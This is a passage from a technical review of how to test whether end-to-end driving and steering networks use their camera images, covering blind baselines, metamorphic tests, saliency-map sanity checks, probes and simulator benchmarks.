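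VAD's lower collision rate amounts to two or three cases out of 4,819. The collision check is also crude. It divides the ground into half-metre squares, and on that grid about 2% of the human driver's own paths overlap an obstacle. Zhai and colleagues call their network an "impractical toy". Its score shows that a planner can do well on these measures without a camera, but not that UniAD or VAD ignore theirs.

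Li and colleagues objected to using the recent positions as input, because a human driver had produced them. A similar blind network without these positions still had an error of 0.35 m. Li and colleagues then tested the trained VAD planner by giving it false inputs.

| Input to VAD | Mean distance from driver's path | Paths that hit a kerb |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.37 m | 2.47% |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 3.71% |
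| Half the true speed | 3.19 m | 2.83% |
| Speed of zero | 6.16 m | 1.23% |

With blank images, VAD could no longer detect any objects or lane lines, yet its planned paths hardly got worse. This is much stronger evidence about VAD than the blind baseline is. The response to a false speed is less clearly a fault. The error at half speed is about half the error at zero speed, as it would be if VAD shortened the path for a slower car. A sound planner would do that too. The kerb measure improved at a speed of zero because the planned path stayed in place and so couldn't hit a kerb.

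*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) gives two possible explanations for insensitivity to images. The network may not have extracted the relevant information, or it may have extracted the information but not used it to plan. The second is more likely for VAD, because VAD detected vehicles and lane lines reasonably well when the images were intact.

Recorded drives can still be useful for testing despite these results. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that the problem lies in the choice of test data and measures. Li and colleagues' own figures support this. When they trained a camera planner to draw a map as well, its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% on turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight roads. Turns made up only 13% of the test data, so the improvement on them didn't show in the average.

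Withholding each input in turn also helps. *PixelPilot* (2026) compares planners given only images with the same planners given only the car's own motion. Two earlier models, including the one He and colleagues tested, had much lower error with motion alone than with images alone. PixelPilot had an error of 0.71 with images alone and 0.90 with motion alone. Removing only the images would not have shown how well it could plan from them.

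### Driving by an old view of the same street

A blank image removes both the road and the traffic, but Löwens and colleagues found a way to remove only the traffic. They ran the image-processing part of DrivoR, a camera-based planner, on the training drives and stored the resulting features with the car's position and heading. For each test scene, their program retrieves up to ten stored views from within 20 m, each from a different drive, and gives them to the planner instead of the live camera features.

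Most of the stored views were recorded weeks before or after the test scene. They contain the layout of the street and perhaps signs of how busy it usually is, but nothing about the vehicles in the test scene. The planner still receives the car's own motion and the navigation command. Löwens and colleagues also trained the planner further on stored views so that it would be familiar with them.

The table compares three versions on several benchmarks. NAVSIM scores short plans, while Bench2Drive and most of the RealEngine tests let the planner drive in a simulator. Scores run from 0 to 100, except for Bench2Drive, where the figures are the share of routes completed successfully.

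| Test | Own motion only | With stored views | With cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIMv1 | 72.9 | 91.1 | 93.7 |
| NAVSIMv2 | 28.3 | 45.0 | 46.7 |
| Bench2Drive | 2.4% | 9.5% | 30.5% |
| RealEngine, open loop | 65.6 | 87.1 | 86.6 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 55.1 | 72.3 | 88.2 |
| RealEngine, with added vehicles or people | 39.2 | 28.1 | 53.8 |
| RealEngine, two planners interacting | 51.9 | 43.4 | 63.9 |

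On NAVSIMv1, the stored views closed 88% of the gap between the version without images and the one with live cameras. With only one stored view, the network scored 89.8. Replacing the views with a detailed street map gave a score of 86.6, so the views probably contain more than road layout.

Löwens and colleagues attribute the high score to the car's motion at the start, which often reveals that the driver is already braking, and to the plan covering only four seconds. The planner also learned to drive more slowly where dense traffic was likely, so it made somewhat less progress along the route but avoided many collisions.

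Neither advantage helped much on Bench2Drive, where every route starts from a standstill and lasts much longer. The stored views closed only a quarter of the gap there. On routes with pedestrians or cyclists, the planner succeeded 3.3% of the time, compared with 36.7% with cameras. But it completed all five routes on which another car merged onto a highway, because slowing down before every merge was enough.

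When RealEngine added new road users, the planner did worse with outdated views than with none. An outdated view may have encouraged it to drive on where it would otherwise have been cautious. The evidence is weak because there were only 21 such tests.

Memorised test streets are an unlikely explanation for DrivoR's results. Löwens and colleagues retrained the camera version without any drives from Pittsburgh, then tested it there. It scored 42.7 on NAVSIMv2, against 39.0 with Pittsburgh in the training data. Removing two simulated towns from the Bench2Drive training data also did not lower either main score, and success in those towns was 27.7% without them in training and 24.1% with them. However, as described earlier, Poh and colleagues found large losses in Pittsburgh for two other planners.

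DrivoR is much larger than the networks considered here. The study audits benchmarks and does not show that DrivoR ignores traffic when it has cameras. A small network that only steers along empty roads should use the shape of the road, so doing well with last month's view would not be a fault. The test becomes useful when the right action depends on something temporary, such as a parked van.

### Should fog change the steering?

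Testing a steering network on an altered image usually requires knowing the right steering angle. Metamorphic testing avoids this by checking a relation between two outputs. *DeepRoad* (2018) illustrates the method with the sine function. A programmer who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 can still check that a program's answers for 0.7 and −0.7 differ only in sign. Similarly, a steering network should give nearly the same angle when an engineer adds fog to a picture, and the opposite angle for its mirror image.

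Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, applied this to three networks that had done well in a public steering contest. They changed the brightness and contrast of road images, blurred, shifted and rotated them, and added artificial rain and fog. A result counted as a fault if it broke the rule

$$(a_i-\hat a_i^{\,\prime})^2\le\lambda\,\text{MSE}$$

where a_i is the driver's angle, â_i′ is the network's angle for the altered image, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images. The factor λ sets the tolerance. With λ = 5, they found 6,339 faults. Fog caused 4,448 of these, of which 4,112 came from a single network, and rain caused 741. After looking through the images, Tian and colleagues judged only 130 of the faults to be false alarms.

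The number of faults depends heavily on λ. Rain caused 6,133 faults with λ = 1 but only 63 with λ = 10. The rule also allows larger errors in less accurate networks, because their MSE is larger. The least accurate of the three networks had the fewest faults, 393. On the scale that Tian and colleagues describe, it could be up to 18° off before the error counted as a fault, compared with 12.5° for the most accurate network.

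The rule is also an imperfect measure of reliance because it compares the network's output for the altered image with the driver's angle, so it can count a frame that the network already got wrong before the edit. Comparing the network's outputs before and after the edit avoids this. Tian and colleagues also excluded simple alterations that changed the average error too much. This was reasonable for large rotations, which can change the correct steering angle, but it could also hide a network's failure to handle brighter images.

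Retraining one network with foggy images cut its error in fog from 0.18 to 0.10. However, the altered training and test images came from a random split of the same recording, so near-identical neighbouring frames in the two sets may account for some of the improvement.

Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, used an image generator to make more realistic changes. They tested a PilotNet-type network in a simulator and checked whether violations of three rules predicted crashes. The rules were that steering should stay about the same when the background changes, when snow is added, or when the lane is narrowed. The last rule is doubtful, because a car near the edge of a wide lane may have to steer back if the lane narrows.

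The snow rule gave a warning for 141 of 196 crashes, along with 72 false alarms. About two-thirds of its warnings were correct, compared with 15% for DeepRoad's method, but the comparison is unfair because the snow rule was tested on only 480 cases without a crash and DeepRoad's method on 3,901. At the same false-alarm rate, the snow rule would have given about 585 false alarms in 3,901 cases, and only 19% of its warnings would have been correct.

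### A test plan for a small steering network

Suppose a small network receives a camera image and the current steering angle, and predicts the angle half a second later. An engineer has recordings from new places and first checks how much of the network's score depends on the camera image. The table gives made-up mean absolute errors for all frames and for those in which the driver begins to turn after a straight stretch.

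| Test | All frames | Start of a turn |
|---|---|---|
| Always straight | 3.0° | 4.0° |
| Keep the present angle | 2.0° | 4.0° |
| Same design, retrained without images | 1.8° | 3.9° |
| Trained network, normal images | 1.0° | 1.3° |
| Trained network, images from other drives | 2.9° | 4.7° |
| Trained network, grey image | 4.1° | 5.6° |

The test of whether the network uses its images is best judged on frames at the start of a turn, because the version without images is almost useless there, even though its error over all frames is 40% lower than that of always steering straight. On these frames, swapping the images raises the trained network's error from 1.3° to 4.7°. This is worse than steering straight, as one would expect if the network is following the wrong road, so the network clearly uses its images. A grey image produces a still larger error but doesn't strengthen this conclusion.

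The next step is to find out which part of the image matters. Bansal and colleagues' simulated scenes with and without a stop sign are a good example to follow, because only the sign differed. Gerstenecker and colleagues could make such changes easily by moving or deleting a single item in their planner's list of objects. With camera images, the engineer needs control edits to show how much the editing itself disturbs the network. All the test images here come from single-lane roads with grass on the left, like most of the training data.

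| Edit | Mean change in steering |
|---|---|
| Grass replaced by other grass | 0.3° |
| Equal area of sky replaced | 0.2° |
| Lane edge made fainter | 0.4° |
| Grass replaced by a guardrail | 2.6° |
| Mirror image (difference from exact reversal) | 2.8° |

The guardrail changes the steering far more than either control edit does, although the correct steering angle is the same. The network therefore relies on the grass, much as the later ALVINN did on the highway. The mirror test is consistent with this, since mirroring moves the grass to the right. That test alone would have been ambiguous, because a mirrored road is also unfamiliar in other ways.

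The engineer then covers the verges in every training and test image and retrains. If the error at the start of a turn is 1.4°, the road alone provides enough information, and training with varied verges is a promising remedy. Afterwards the engineer should repeat the guardrail edit on new images and, if possible, test on real recordings of roads with guardrails, in case the network has only learned to cope with edited-in guardrails.

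It is best to decide before testing how large a change counts as a fault, because the totals in *DeepTest* change easily with the threshold. With a limit of 1°, only the guardrail and the mirror image would count as faults here.

This plan revealed the network's reliance on the grass because the engineer thought to replace the grass. If the network had instead relied on a reflection of the dashboard in the windscreen, every edit in the table might have left its steering almost unchanged.

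## Can looking inside the network show which features it uses?

An attribution map, or saliency map, colours each pixel of an image according to how much it seems to affect the network's output. Such a map could help an engineer notice a dashboard reflection that nobody had thought to edit. But some maps also highlight things the network doesn't use, so they are more useful for suggesting tests than for replacing them.

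### A map worked out by hand

The simplest map shows the gradient, which is how fast the steering angle changes as each pixel gets brighter. Back-propagation already calculates gradients for the weights during training, and the same procedure can continue back to the pixels.

In a linear network, the contributions are exact. Suppose a network steers by three pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and positive angles are to the right:

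$$\text{steering}=2.6-12v+5l+s$$

Here v is a pixel on the left verge, l is one on the lane line and s is one in the sky. The gradient is the three weights, so it is the same for every image. Each pixel's contribution is its weight times its brightness. In the frame below, the contributions and the constant of 2.6° add up to 6.3°.

| Pixel | Weight | Brightness | Contribution compared with black | Average brightness | Contribution compared with average |
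|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verge (dark grass) | −12 | 0.1 | −1.2° | 0.5 | 4.8° |
| Lane line | 5 | 0.8 | 4.0° | 0.5 | 1.5° |
| Sky | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9° | 0.9 | 0° |

With black as the baseline, the grass has a small contribution only because it is nearly black, and the lane line seems to matter most. If a pale guardrail replaced the grass and raised the verge pixel to 0.6, the steering would fall by 6°, to 0.3°. With the average image as the baseline, for which the network steers straight, the grass accounts for 4.8° of the 6.3°. Both calculations are exact, so an engineer has to choose a baseline that suits the question. Black would be a poor choice for finding out whether ALVINN used the dark grass beside its highway.

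In a nonlinear network, the gradient describes the effect of only tiny changes in the input. Suppose the steering angle rises by 8° per unit of brightness as a lane line brightens from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 4°. At a brightness of 0.8 the gradient is zero, although the line accounts for the whole 4°. Integrated gradients averages the slope over every brightness from a baseline to the actual value, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two. With a black baseline, the average slope is 5° per unit, which gives 5 × 0.8 = 4°.

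Maps can also hide a cue that is spread over the whole image. If each of ALVINN's 960 pixels had a weight of 0.02, brightening the whole image by 0.1 would change the steering angle by 1.9°. A single lane-line pixel with a weight of 2 would look 100 times as important on the map, but brightening it by 0.1 would change the angle by only 0.2°.

### How NVIDIA mapped PilotNet

Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, describe a method fast enough to run while the car is driving. It uses the network's activations instead of gradients. Each convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, which are grids showing where in the image certain patterns appear. The program then builds the attribution map in four steps:

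1. It averages the feature maps in each layer into a single grid.
2. It enlarges the deepest layer's grid to the size of the one before it and multiplies the two, point by point.
3. It enlarges the result and multiplies it by the next grid, and so on back to the image.
4. It rescales the final grid to run from 0 to 1.

Deep layers contain mostly relevant information but have coarse grids, while early layers have fine grids full of irrelevant detail. Multiplying their activations keeps the detail only where the deep layers are also active. Calculating the resulting map took 2.0 milliseconds, compared with 24.6 for an older method that produced similar maps.

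However, the calculation leaves out PilotNet's last three layers, which turn the features into a steering command. If the verge has average activations of 0.9 and 0.8 in two convolutional layers, and the lane line has 0.5 and 0.4, the products are 0.72 and 0.20. The verge then looks 3.6 times as important, even if the last three layers multiply everything from it by zero. The paper's theory likewise covers only how pixels contribute to the last convolutional layer.

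The maps can still provide leads. For one network trained on 190,000 road images, they highlighted the lane markings more strongly as training went on. When the left marking disappeared between two frames, the highlight moved to the right one. In another example, the map highlighted other cars instead of the lane markings, which would be worth investigating.

### Moving the highlighted parts

Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues applied this method to PilotNet in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (2017). The maps highlighted lane lines and the lower parts of cars but not a crosswalk line running across the road. They highlighted parked cars on a street without lane lines and the grass at the edge of another road. They also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle of a kind that probably never appeared in the training data.

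Bojarski and colleagues concluded that PilotNet uses these cues much as a human driver would, but the picture alone can't establish that. Grass at the edge of the road is a sensible cue on some roads, but it also misled ALVINN.

They therefore tested the maps by moving parts of the image sideways. They selected the pixels where the map exceeded a threshold and extended these regions by 30 pixels, because each deep unit covers a wide area. Then they moved only these regions, only the background, or the whole image, and measured the median change in steering over 200 images. Moving the highlighted regions changed the steering almost as much as moving the whole image, while moving the background had a much smaller effect.

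This test is much stronger evidence than the map because it measures the output of the whole network, including the steering layers that the map leaves out. If those layers did not use the highlighted regions, moving the regions would have made little difference to the output.

The test still can't show which highlighted object matters. A lane line extended by 30 pixels on each side becomes a band over 60 pixels wide, which may include the grass next to it. The test also moved all the highlighted objects together, so a network that steered only by the grass could have passed. Bojarski and colleagues chose the 30-pixel margin by trial and error and did not compare the result with that of moving random regions of the same total area.

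*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017) tests which parts of an image affect a driving network's output. The network calculates an attention weight for each part. A program groups the parts with high weights into patches, then sets the weights in one patch at a time to zero and measures the effect on the output. The final map keeps only the patches that affect the output.

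### A controller with 19 neurons

An engineer could examine every neuron in a small enough controller, and so might not need a map. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) built a steering controller of 19 neurons and 253 connections, inspired by the nervous system of a worm. It receives 32 features from a set of convolutional layers and has a short memory of earlier frames. According to Yuan (2020), the whole network is 63 times smaller than a leading convolutional one, and its controller has 970 times fewer connections than that of an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network.

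The LSTM had the best score on recorded drives but failed to drive a real car properly when there were disturbances. The small controller was less affected by noisy camera images. Hasani (2020), in *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*, suggests that an LSTM may learn accidental links with events far in the past, whereas keeping to a lane requires only the last few seconds.

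In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani says that the small networks focus on "the curbside and the horizon" and calls this unique among AI systems. The road tests were on a private track without lane markings, where the edge of the road was an obvious cue, so the maps may partly reflect the track. The maps also cover only the convolutional layers, so they can't show what the 19 neurons did with the features.

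Later work has extended the comparison, but much of it also relies on maps. In *Causal Navigation* (2021), by the same group, a drone learned to fly towards a red cube. VisualBackProp maps highlighted the cube for the small circuit but not for three other recurrent designs.

*Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (2026) compares maps from small lane-keeping networks before and after adding noise to 1,600 summer images and 1,600 winter ones. The maps from LRC, a newer worm-inspired design, were much more stable than those from the other designs. Stability is useful in a controller, but it doesn't show that a network uses the right features, since a network that always steered by the grass could also have a stable map.

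In *Neuronal Attention Circuit (NAC) for Representation Learning* (2025), several networks chose the right steering action in a simulated racing game about 80% of the time. Their maps highlighted different parts of the image, and one network's highlights drifted off the road. That drift could be a fault that doesn't show up in the accuracy score, or it could have no effect on driving. Changing the scenery beside the track while each network drives would help show which is true.

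### Do the maps change when the weights do?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, redrawing the maps as they went. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks reached over 95% training accuracy, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels. A map that helps to find faults should change a lot in both tests.

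| Map | Result when the weights became random |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed clearly |
| GradCAM, which weights the last convolutional feature maps by their effect on the output | Changed clearly |
| Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back | Hardly changed |
| Gradient times input, and integrated gradients | Signs changed, but the object's outline remained |

Multiplying a gradient by the image leaves the image's outlines visible even if the gradient is random. Some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Lane lines and kerbs are sharp edges, so such a map could look convincing for any steering network.

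Adebayo and colleagues did not test VisualBackProp, but its design means it would fail the first steps of the weight test. Randomising PilotNet's last three layers would ruin the steering but leave the map unchanged.

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) also warn that guided backpropagation produces clearer pictures that depend less on the network's answer. Defenders reply that the choice of test images matters. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses pictures with two objects, only one of which determines the right answer. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and passed the modified checks.

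Other work supports part of the original result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) finds that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to randomised weights. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input so that it responds much more strongly to randomisation. A method can pass the check and still highlight the wrong features, because the check only tests whether its maps depend on the weights.

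### Can people find a cue they don't know about?

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to rely on a misleading cue. In one task, they put a hospital tag on every training X-ray of a pre-pubertal child's hand. They classed a network as relying on the tag if adding one to other X-rays changed its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. For a network to count as sound, that rate had to be below 10% for every cue and class.

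They then tested both kinds of network on images with a tag and compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag. A similarity of 1 means the maps are identical, while unrelated images score close to 0.

| Task | Gradient, network relies on tag | Gradient, sound network | Guided backpropagation, network relies on tag | Guided backpropagation, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
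| Knee arthritis | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dog breed | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also did so to a large extent when it didn't. For dog breeds, the sound network's gradient map was slightly closer to the ideal. A bright patch on a map is therefore weak evidence that a network uses what is there. None of the maps reliably revealed the misleading cue when it was a blurred background.

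Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend networks that identify dog breeds for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without explanations of the network's answers, the median rating of the faulty network was 4. Explanations made people who had not been warned about possible misleading cues more cautious, lowering the median to 3, but did not lead them to reject the network.

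Among people who had been warned, only those using TCAV gave the faulty network a median rating below 3. TCAV measures how strongly an answer depends on a concept the user defines in advance, so it can test a suspicion but is unlikely to reveal a cue nobody has considered. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the cue is unknown, and argues that some may be effective.

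### Information that the network does not use

A probe tests whether a network's internal activations contain a particular kind of information. The engineer records the activations for many images, then trains a simple model, usually a linear one, to predict a known value from them, such as the car's distance from the middle of the lane. This training doesn't change the network. If the probe is accurate on new drives, the activations contain that information.

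A probe can read a feature from a network even if the steering doesn't depend on that feature. Suppose a network has two hidden units, where h₁ is the distance from the middle of the lane and h₂ is the size of a patch of grass. If its steering is 0 × h₁ + 3 × h₂, a probe can read the lane position perfectly from h₁, but changing h₁ has no effect on the steering. TransFuser may be a real example, since it drew accurate maps of the road even when its planned path cut the corner.

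A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. On ALVINN's highway, the size of the grass triangle revealed the van's position, so a probe could have predicted it from units that responded only to grass. Testing the probe on images with a guardrail would expose this. Another check is to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, because even random weights can produce useful features. If that probe is nearly as accurate, training the network has added little.

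*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) compares neurons in a small lane-following controller with the car's heading error and distance from the middle of the lane. One neuron provided finer control when the car was to the right of the middle. The next step is to change the activations. The experimenters did this by removing neurons, and they recorded how the driving changed.

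In large planners, testing every neuron this way takes too much computation. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) uses attribution to shortlist twice as many internal features as it needs, then changes each one directly to find those that affect the plan. This shortlist is hardly necessary for a small network. Testing all 19 neurons in Lechner and colleagues' controller takes 19 runs through the test images, and testing every pair, in case one neuron can substitute for another, takes 171.

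### From a bright patch to an edited image

A gradient map can save a lot of work because an image has too many pixels to test one by one. In an invented example, an engineer averages the absolute values of the gradient maps over 500 frames. Lane lines move between frames, but a reflection in the windscreen stays in place, so it shows up as a distinct patch. The engineer then replaces each highlighted region with the same region from another drive and, as a control, replaces an equal area that the map leaves dark.

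| Region | Share of the map's total | Change in steering when replaced | Change for an equal dark area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane edges | 45% | 3.1° | 0.3° |
| Distant trees | 20% | 0.2° | 0.2° |
| Windscreen reflection | 15% | 1.9° | 0.2° |

The trees don't affect the steering, even though they were brighter on the map than the reflection. The reflection affects the steering and shouldn't, so the engineer can cover it or vary it in the training images, retrain and repeat the replacement. Changing the brightness and sharpness of the whole image is also worthwhile, because the map could miss a cue spread over every pixel.

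## How far can simulation stand in for a road test?

Replacing part of an image shows how one steering angle changes, but finding out where the car would be a few seconds later requires a road test or a simulator. Simulators differ in how much of the view the network can affect, and this largely determines which faults they can reveal.

| Test | Drifting out of the lane | Failing to start | A cue that fails off the recorded path | Ignoring other traffic |
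|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded video, shifted sideways | Yes, up to about 1 m | No | Partly | No |
| One short plan from a recorded view | Only over a few seconds | Partly | No | Partly |
| Short plans from synthetic nearby views | Partly | Partly | Yes, close to the path | Partly |
| Street rebuilt from recordings | Yes | Yes, if the car starts at rest | Yes | Mainly if the test adds vehicles |
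| Fully artificial world | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Shifting the recorded video

NVIDIA tested PilotNet in a simulator of the first kind before each road test. In 2016, Bojarski and colleagues took videos from a car with a human driver and marked the centre of the lane by hand in every frame. Their simulator then repeated four steps:

1. It shifted and rotated the current frame to match the simulated car's position in the lane.
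2. PilotNet output a steering command for that frame.
3. A model of the car's motion calculated the new position and heading.
4. The simulator moved on to the next frame of the recording.

Whenever the car was more than 1 m from the centre, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back. Bojarski and colleagues assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds, which gives the score

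$$\text{autonomy}=\left(1-\frac{6\times\text{interventions}}{\text{seconds of driving}}\right)\times 100$$

The autonomy score counts each intervention as six seconds of lost autonomy, so ten interventions in 600 seconds give 90%. The test routes took about three hours, so a score of 98% would mean about 36 interventions. The score can be negative because the simulator resets the car instantly, which allows interventions less than six seconds apart. A network that left its lane every three seconds would score −100%.

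This test would quickly expose a network that always steers straight. On a bend with a radius of 200 m, the car would be 1 m off course after 20 m, which takes 1.5 seconds at 30 mph. The network might still score well on a mostly straight route, so an engineer should count interventions on bends separately. The test would also expose a network that copies the last steering angle, because the network itself now produces that angle.

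Other faults can't show up in the simulation. PilotNet only steers, and the recorded video keeps playing whatever the network does, so the car can't fail to start. Other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. Grass beside the road shifts along with the lane, so a network that steers by the grass would do well.

On a typical real drive, PilotNet steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. It also drove 10 miles on a divided highway without an intervention. Bojarski and colleagues don't give the simulator's score for the same network, so it is unknown how closely the simulator and road results agree.

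### Scoring a four-second plan

*NAVSIM* (2024) avoids artificial images altogether. The planner receives one real recorded view and outputs a path for the next four seconds. A program then moves a simulated car along that path while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

$$\text{score}=N\times D\times\frac{5P+5T+2C}{12}$$

N is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a fixed object and 1 otherwise. D is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 if it doesn't. P measures the car's progress relative to that of a good rule-based planner, T is 1 if the car keeps a safe margin from others, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable.

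Suppose the car is waiting at a light that has turned green, and the planner keeps it stopped. The car hits nothing, stays on the road and gives a comfortable ride, so only P is zero and the score is 7/12, or 58%. On a longer route, the same fault could leave the car stuck at the light.

The choice of scenes matters too. On unselected recordings, a rule that kept the car's speed and direction constant scored 79%, compared with 91% for the human driver. After scenes that this rule handled well were removed, along with scenes where even the human scored badly, the rule scored 22% and the human 95%.

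Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a second stage to test recovery from small errors. They rebuilt each street with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft-edged coloured blobs. They then rendered views from points up to 2 m to either side of the driver's position after four seconds, and at various distances along the road. The planner makes a new plan from each view, and the views closest to the end of its first plan count most.

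At the usual setting, a view d metres away gets a weight of e^(−d²/0.2). Views 0.2 m and 0.5 m away get weights of 0.82 and 0.29, so if they were the only two, they would count for 74% and 26% of the second stage. The final score is the product of the two stages.

Cao and colleagues compared these scores with the closed-loop scores of 83 planners, which drove for eight seconds in the nuPlan simulator. The two-stage score explained 80% of the variation in the closed-loop scores, and a single stage explained 70%. The average distance from the human driver's path explained almost none. The two-stage test needed about 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 in closed loop.

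However, nuPlan gives planners the exact positions of the road and other vehicles, so none of the 83 planners used camera images. The agreement is therefore weak evidence about whether the test can catch a network that relies on the wrong part of an image. Cao and colleagues also make no claim about agreement with real driving. Löwens and colleagues add that the second stage always starts from a legal position with plausible motion, so errors have less chance to build up than on a long route.

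This test doesn't work as it stands for a small network that outputs only the current steering angle, because the test scores a four-second plan. An engineer could still use the synthetic views to check whether the network steers back towards the lane.

### Rebuilding the whole street

With enough computing power, a simulator can make new images at every step. *RealEngine* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt 14 recorded scenes to do this. It kept vehicles separate from the background and matched the lighting and shadows, so it could add hazards that were not in any recording, such as a car that suddenly changes lane. The table shows four existing planners' scores out of 100, calculated with a version of NAVSIM's formula.

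| Planner | Recorded views | Closed loop | Added hazards | Two planners interacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 59.6 | 47.5 | 44.4 | 46.3 |
| VAD | 66.1 | 53.0 | 37.0 | 28.8 |
| TransFuser | 69.1 | 57.9 | 42.2 | 55.0 |
| DiffusionDrive | 69.5 | 61.3 | 53.8 | 51.9 |

Every planner lost between 8 and 13 points in closed loop, but their ranking stayed the same. Jiang and colleagues found that successive plans were often inconsistent, and the resulting errors built up until the car left the road.

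With new traffic, VAD fell from third place to last, and with added hazards it barely beat the rule of constant speed and direction, which scored 36.3. A planner's rank on recorded traffic is therefore a poor guide to how it handles hazards. But the tests are small, so one failure can change a score by 7 points in the first two columns and by 5 in the hazard tests.

*HUGSIM* (2024) does something similar with more than 70 recordings from four datasets. According to *Latent-WAM++* (2026), the test set has 436 scenarios, ranging in difficulty from easy (80 scenarios) to "extreme" (103). The score is the average of safety and comfort over the drive, multiplied by the share of the route completed, so a car that never starts scores zero instead of the 58% it gets on NAVSIM.

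Even a closed-loop test can be easy. Löwens and colleagues note that the 87 HUGSIM scenarios based on nuScenes come from only 12 routes, most of them straight. In these scenarios, DrivoR scored 36.4 with its cameras and 29.1 without images, and the version that used old views of the street scored in between. An engineer should therefore run a blind baseline in the simulator as well as on recordings.

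### Driving in an artificial town

In CARLA, everything the car sees is computer-generated, and other vehicles react to the car. Bench2Drive uses CARLA for 220 short routes covering 44 kinds of situation, such as another car merging onto a highway. The car starts from a standstill, so Bench2Drive is a good test for networks that fail to start moving.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving score that multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but runs one red light and hits one vehicle scores 100 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 42.

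For eight planners with published results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, the rank correlation between the two tests was 0.90, where 1 would mean that both put the planners in exactly the same order. For seven planners with published distances from the driver's path, the correlation between that distance and the driving score was −0.36, too weak to distinguish from chance.

A correlation of 0.90 from eight planners is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.98. The planners also differed in size, sensors and training data, and planners that are stronger overall may do well on any reasonable test. The correlation could be much weaker among several versions of one small network.

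Three pairs of planners ranked in the opposite order on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. SafeDrive moved the most, from third on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its cautious driving, which CARLA's usual rules penalize. But the driving score used in this comparison leaves out slow driving and reports it separately, so that penalty should not have applied. The swaps could also be due to chance, since the planners in each pair were 6 to 9 points apart on Bench2Drive and a single planner's score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

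### Learning from recordings or from practice

The clearest comparison of prediction error and simulated driving comes from comma.ai, which develops openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of a driving network. The first learned only from recordings. The second learned in a simulator that shifted recorded images using each pixel's estimated distance. The third learned in a world model, a large network that generates the next camera image from earlier images and the car's movement.

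Only the small final part of the network, which turns image features into actions, learned in these different ways. During practice, another model supplied the correct actions. It had the human driver's position from a few seconds later, so it could plan a way back to that position from wherever the network had taken the car.

Goff and colleagues tested the steering of all three in MetaDrive, a different simulator, with the car starting slightly out of position. They also measured the error in the predicted paths on 1,500 held-out recordings.

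| Test | Recordings only | Shifted images | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out recordings | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |
| Settled into a good lane position | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

An engineer who chose the version with the lowest error would have picked the one that failed 31 of 44 driving tests. The difference is far too large to be chance. But it doesn't prove that a network has to practise in a simulator, because Goff and colleagues didn't test a version trained like PilotNet, on a fixed set of shifted images with corrected steering.

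### Can a network learn the simulator instead of the road?

The main objection to these tests is that a network may rely on features that exist only in the simulator. Goff and colleagues saw this happen when their network was trained on shifted images. Flaws in the images grew with the car's distance from the recorded path, and the network used them to predict the correct action.

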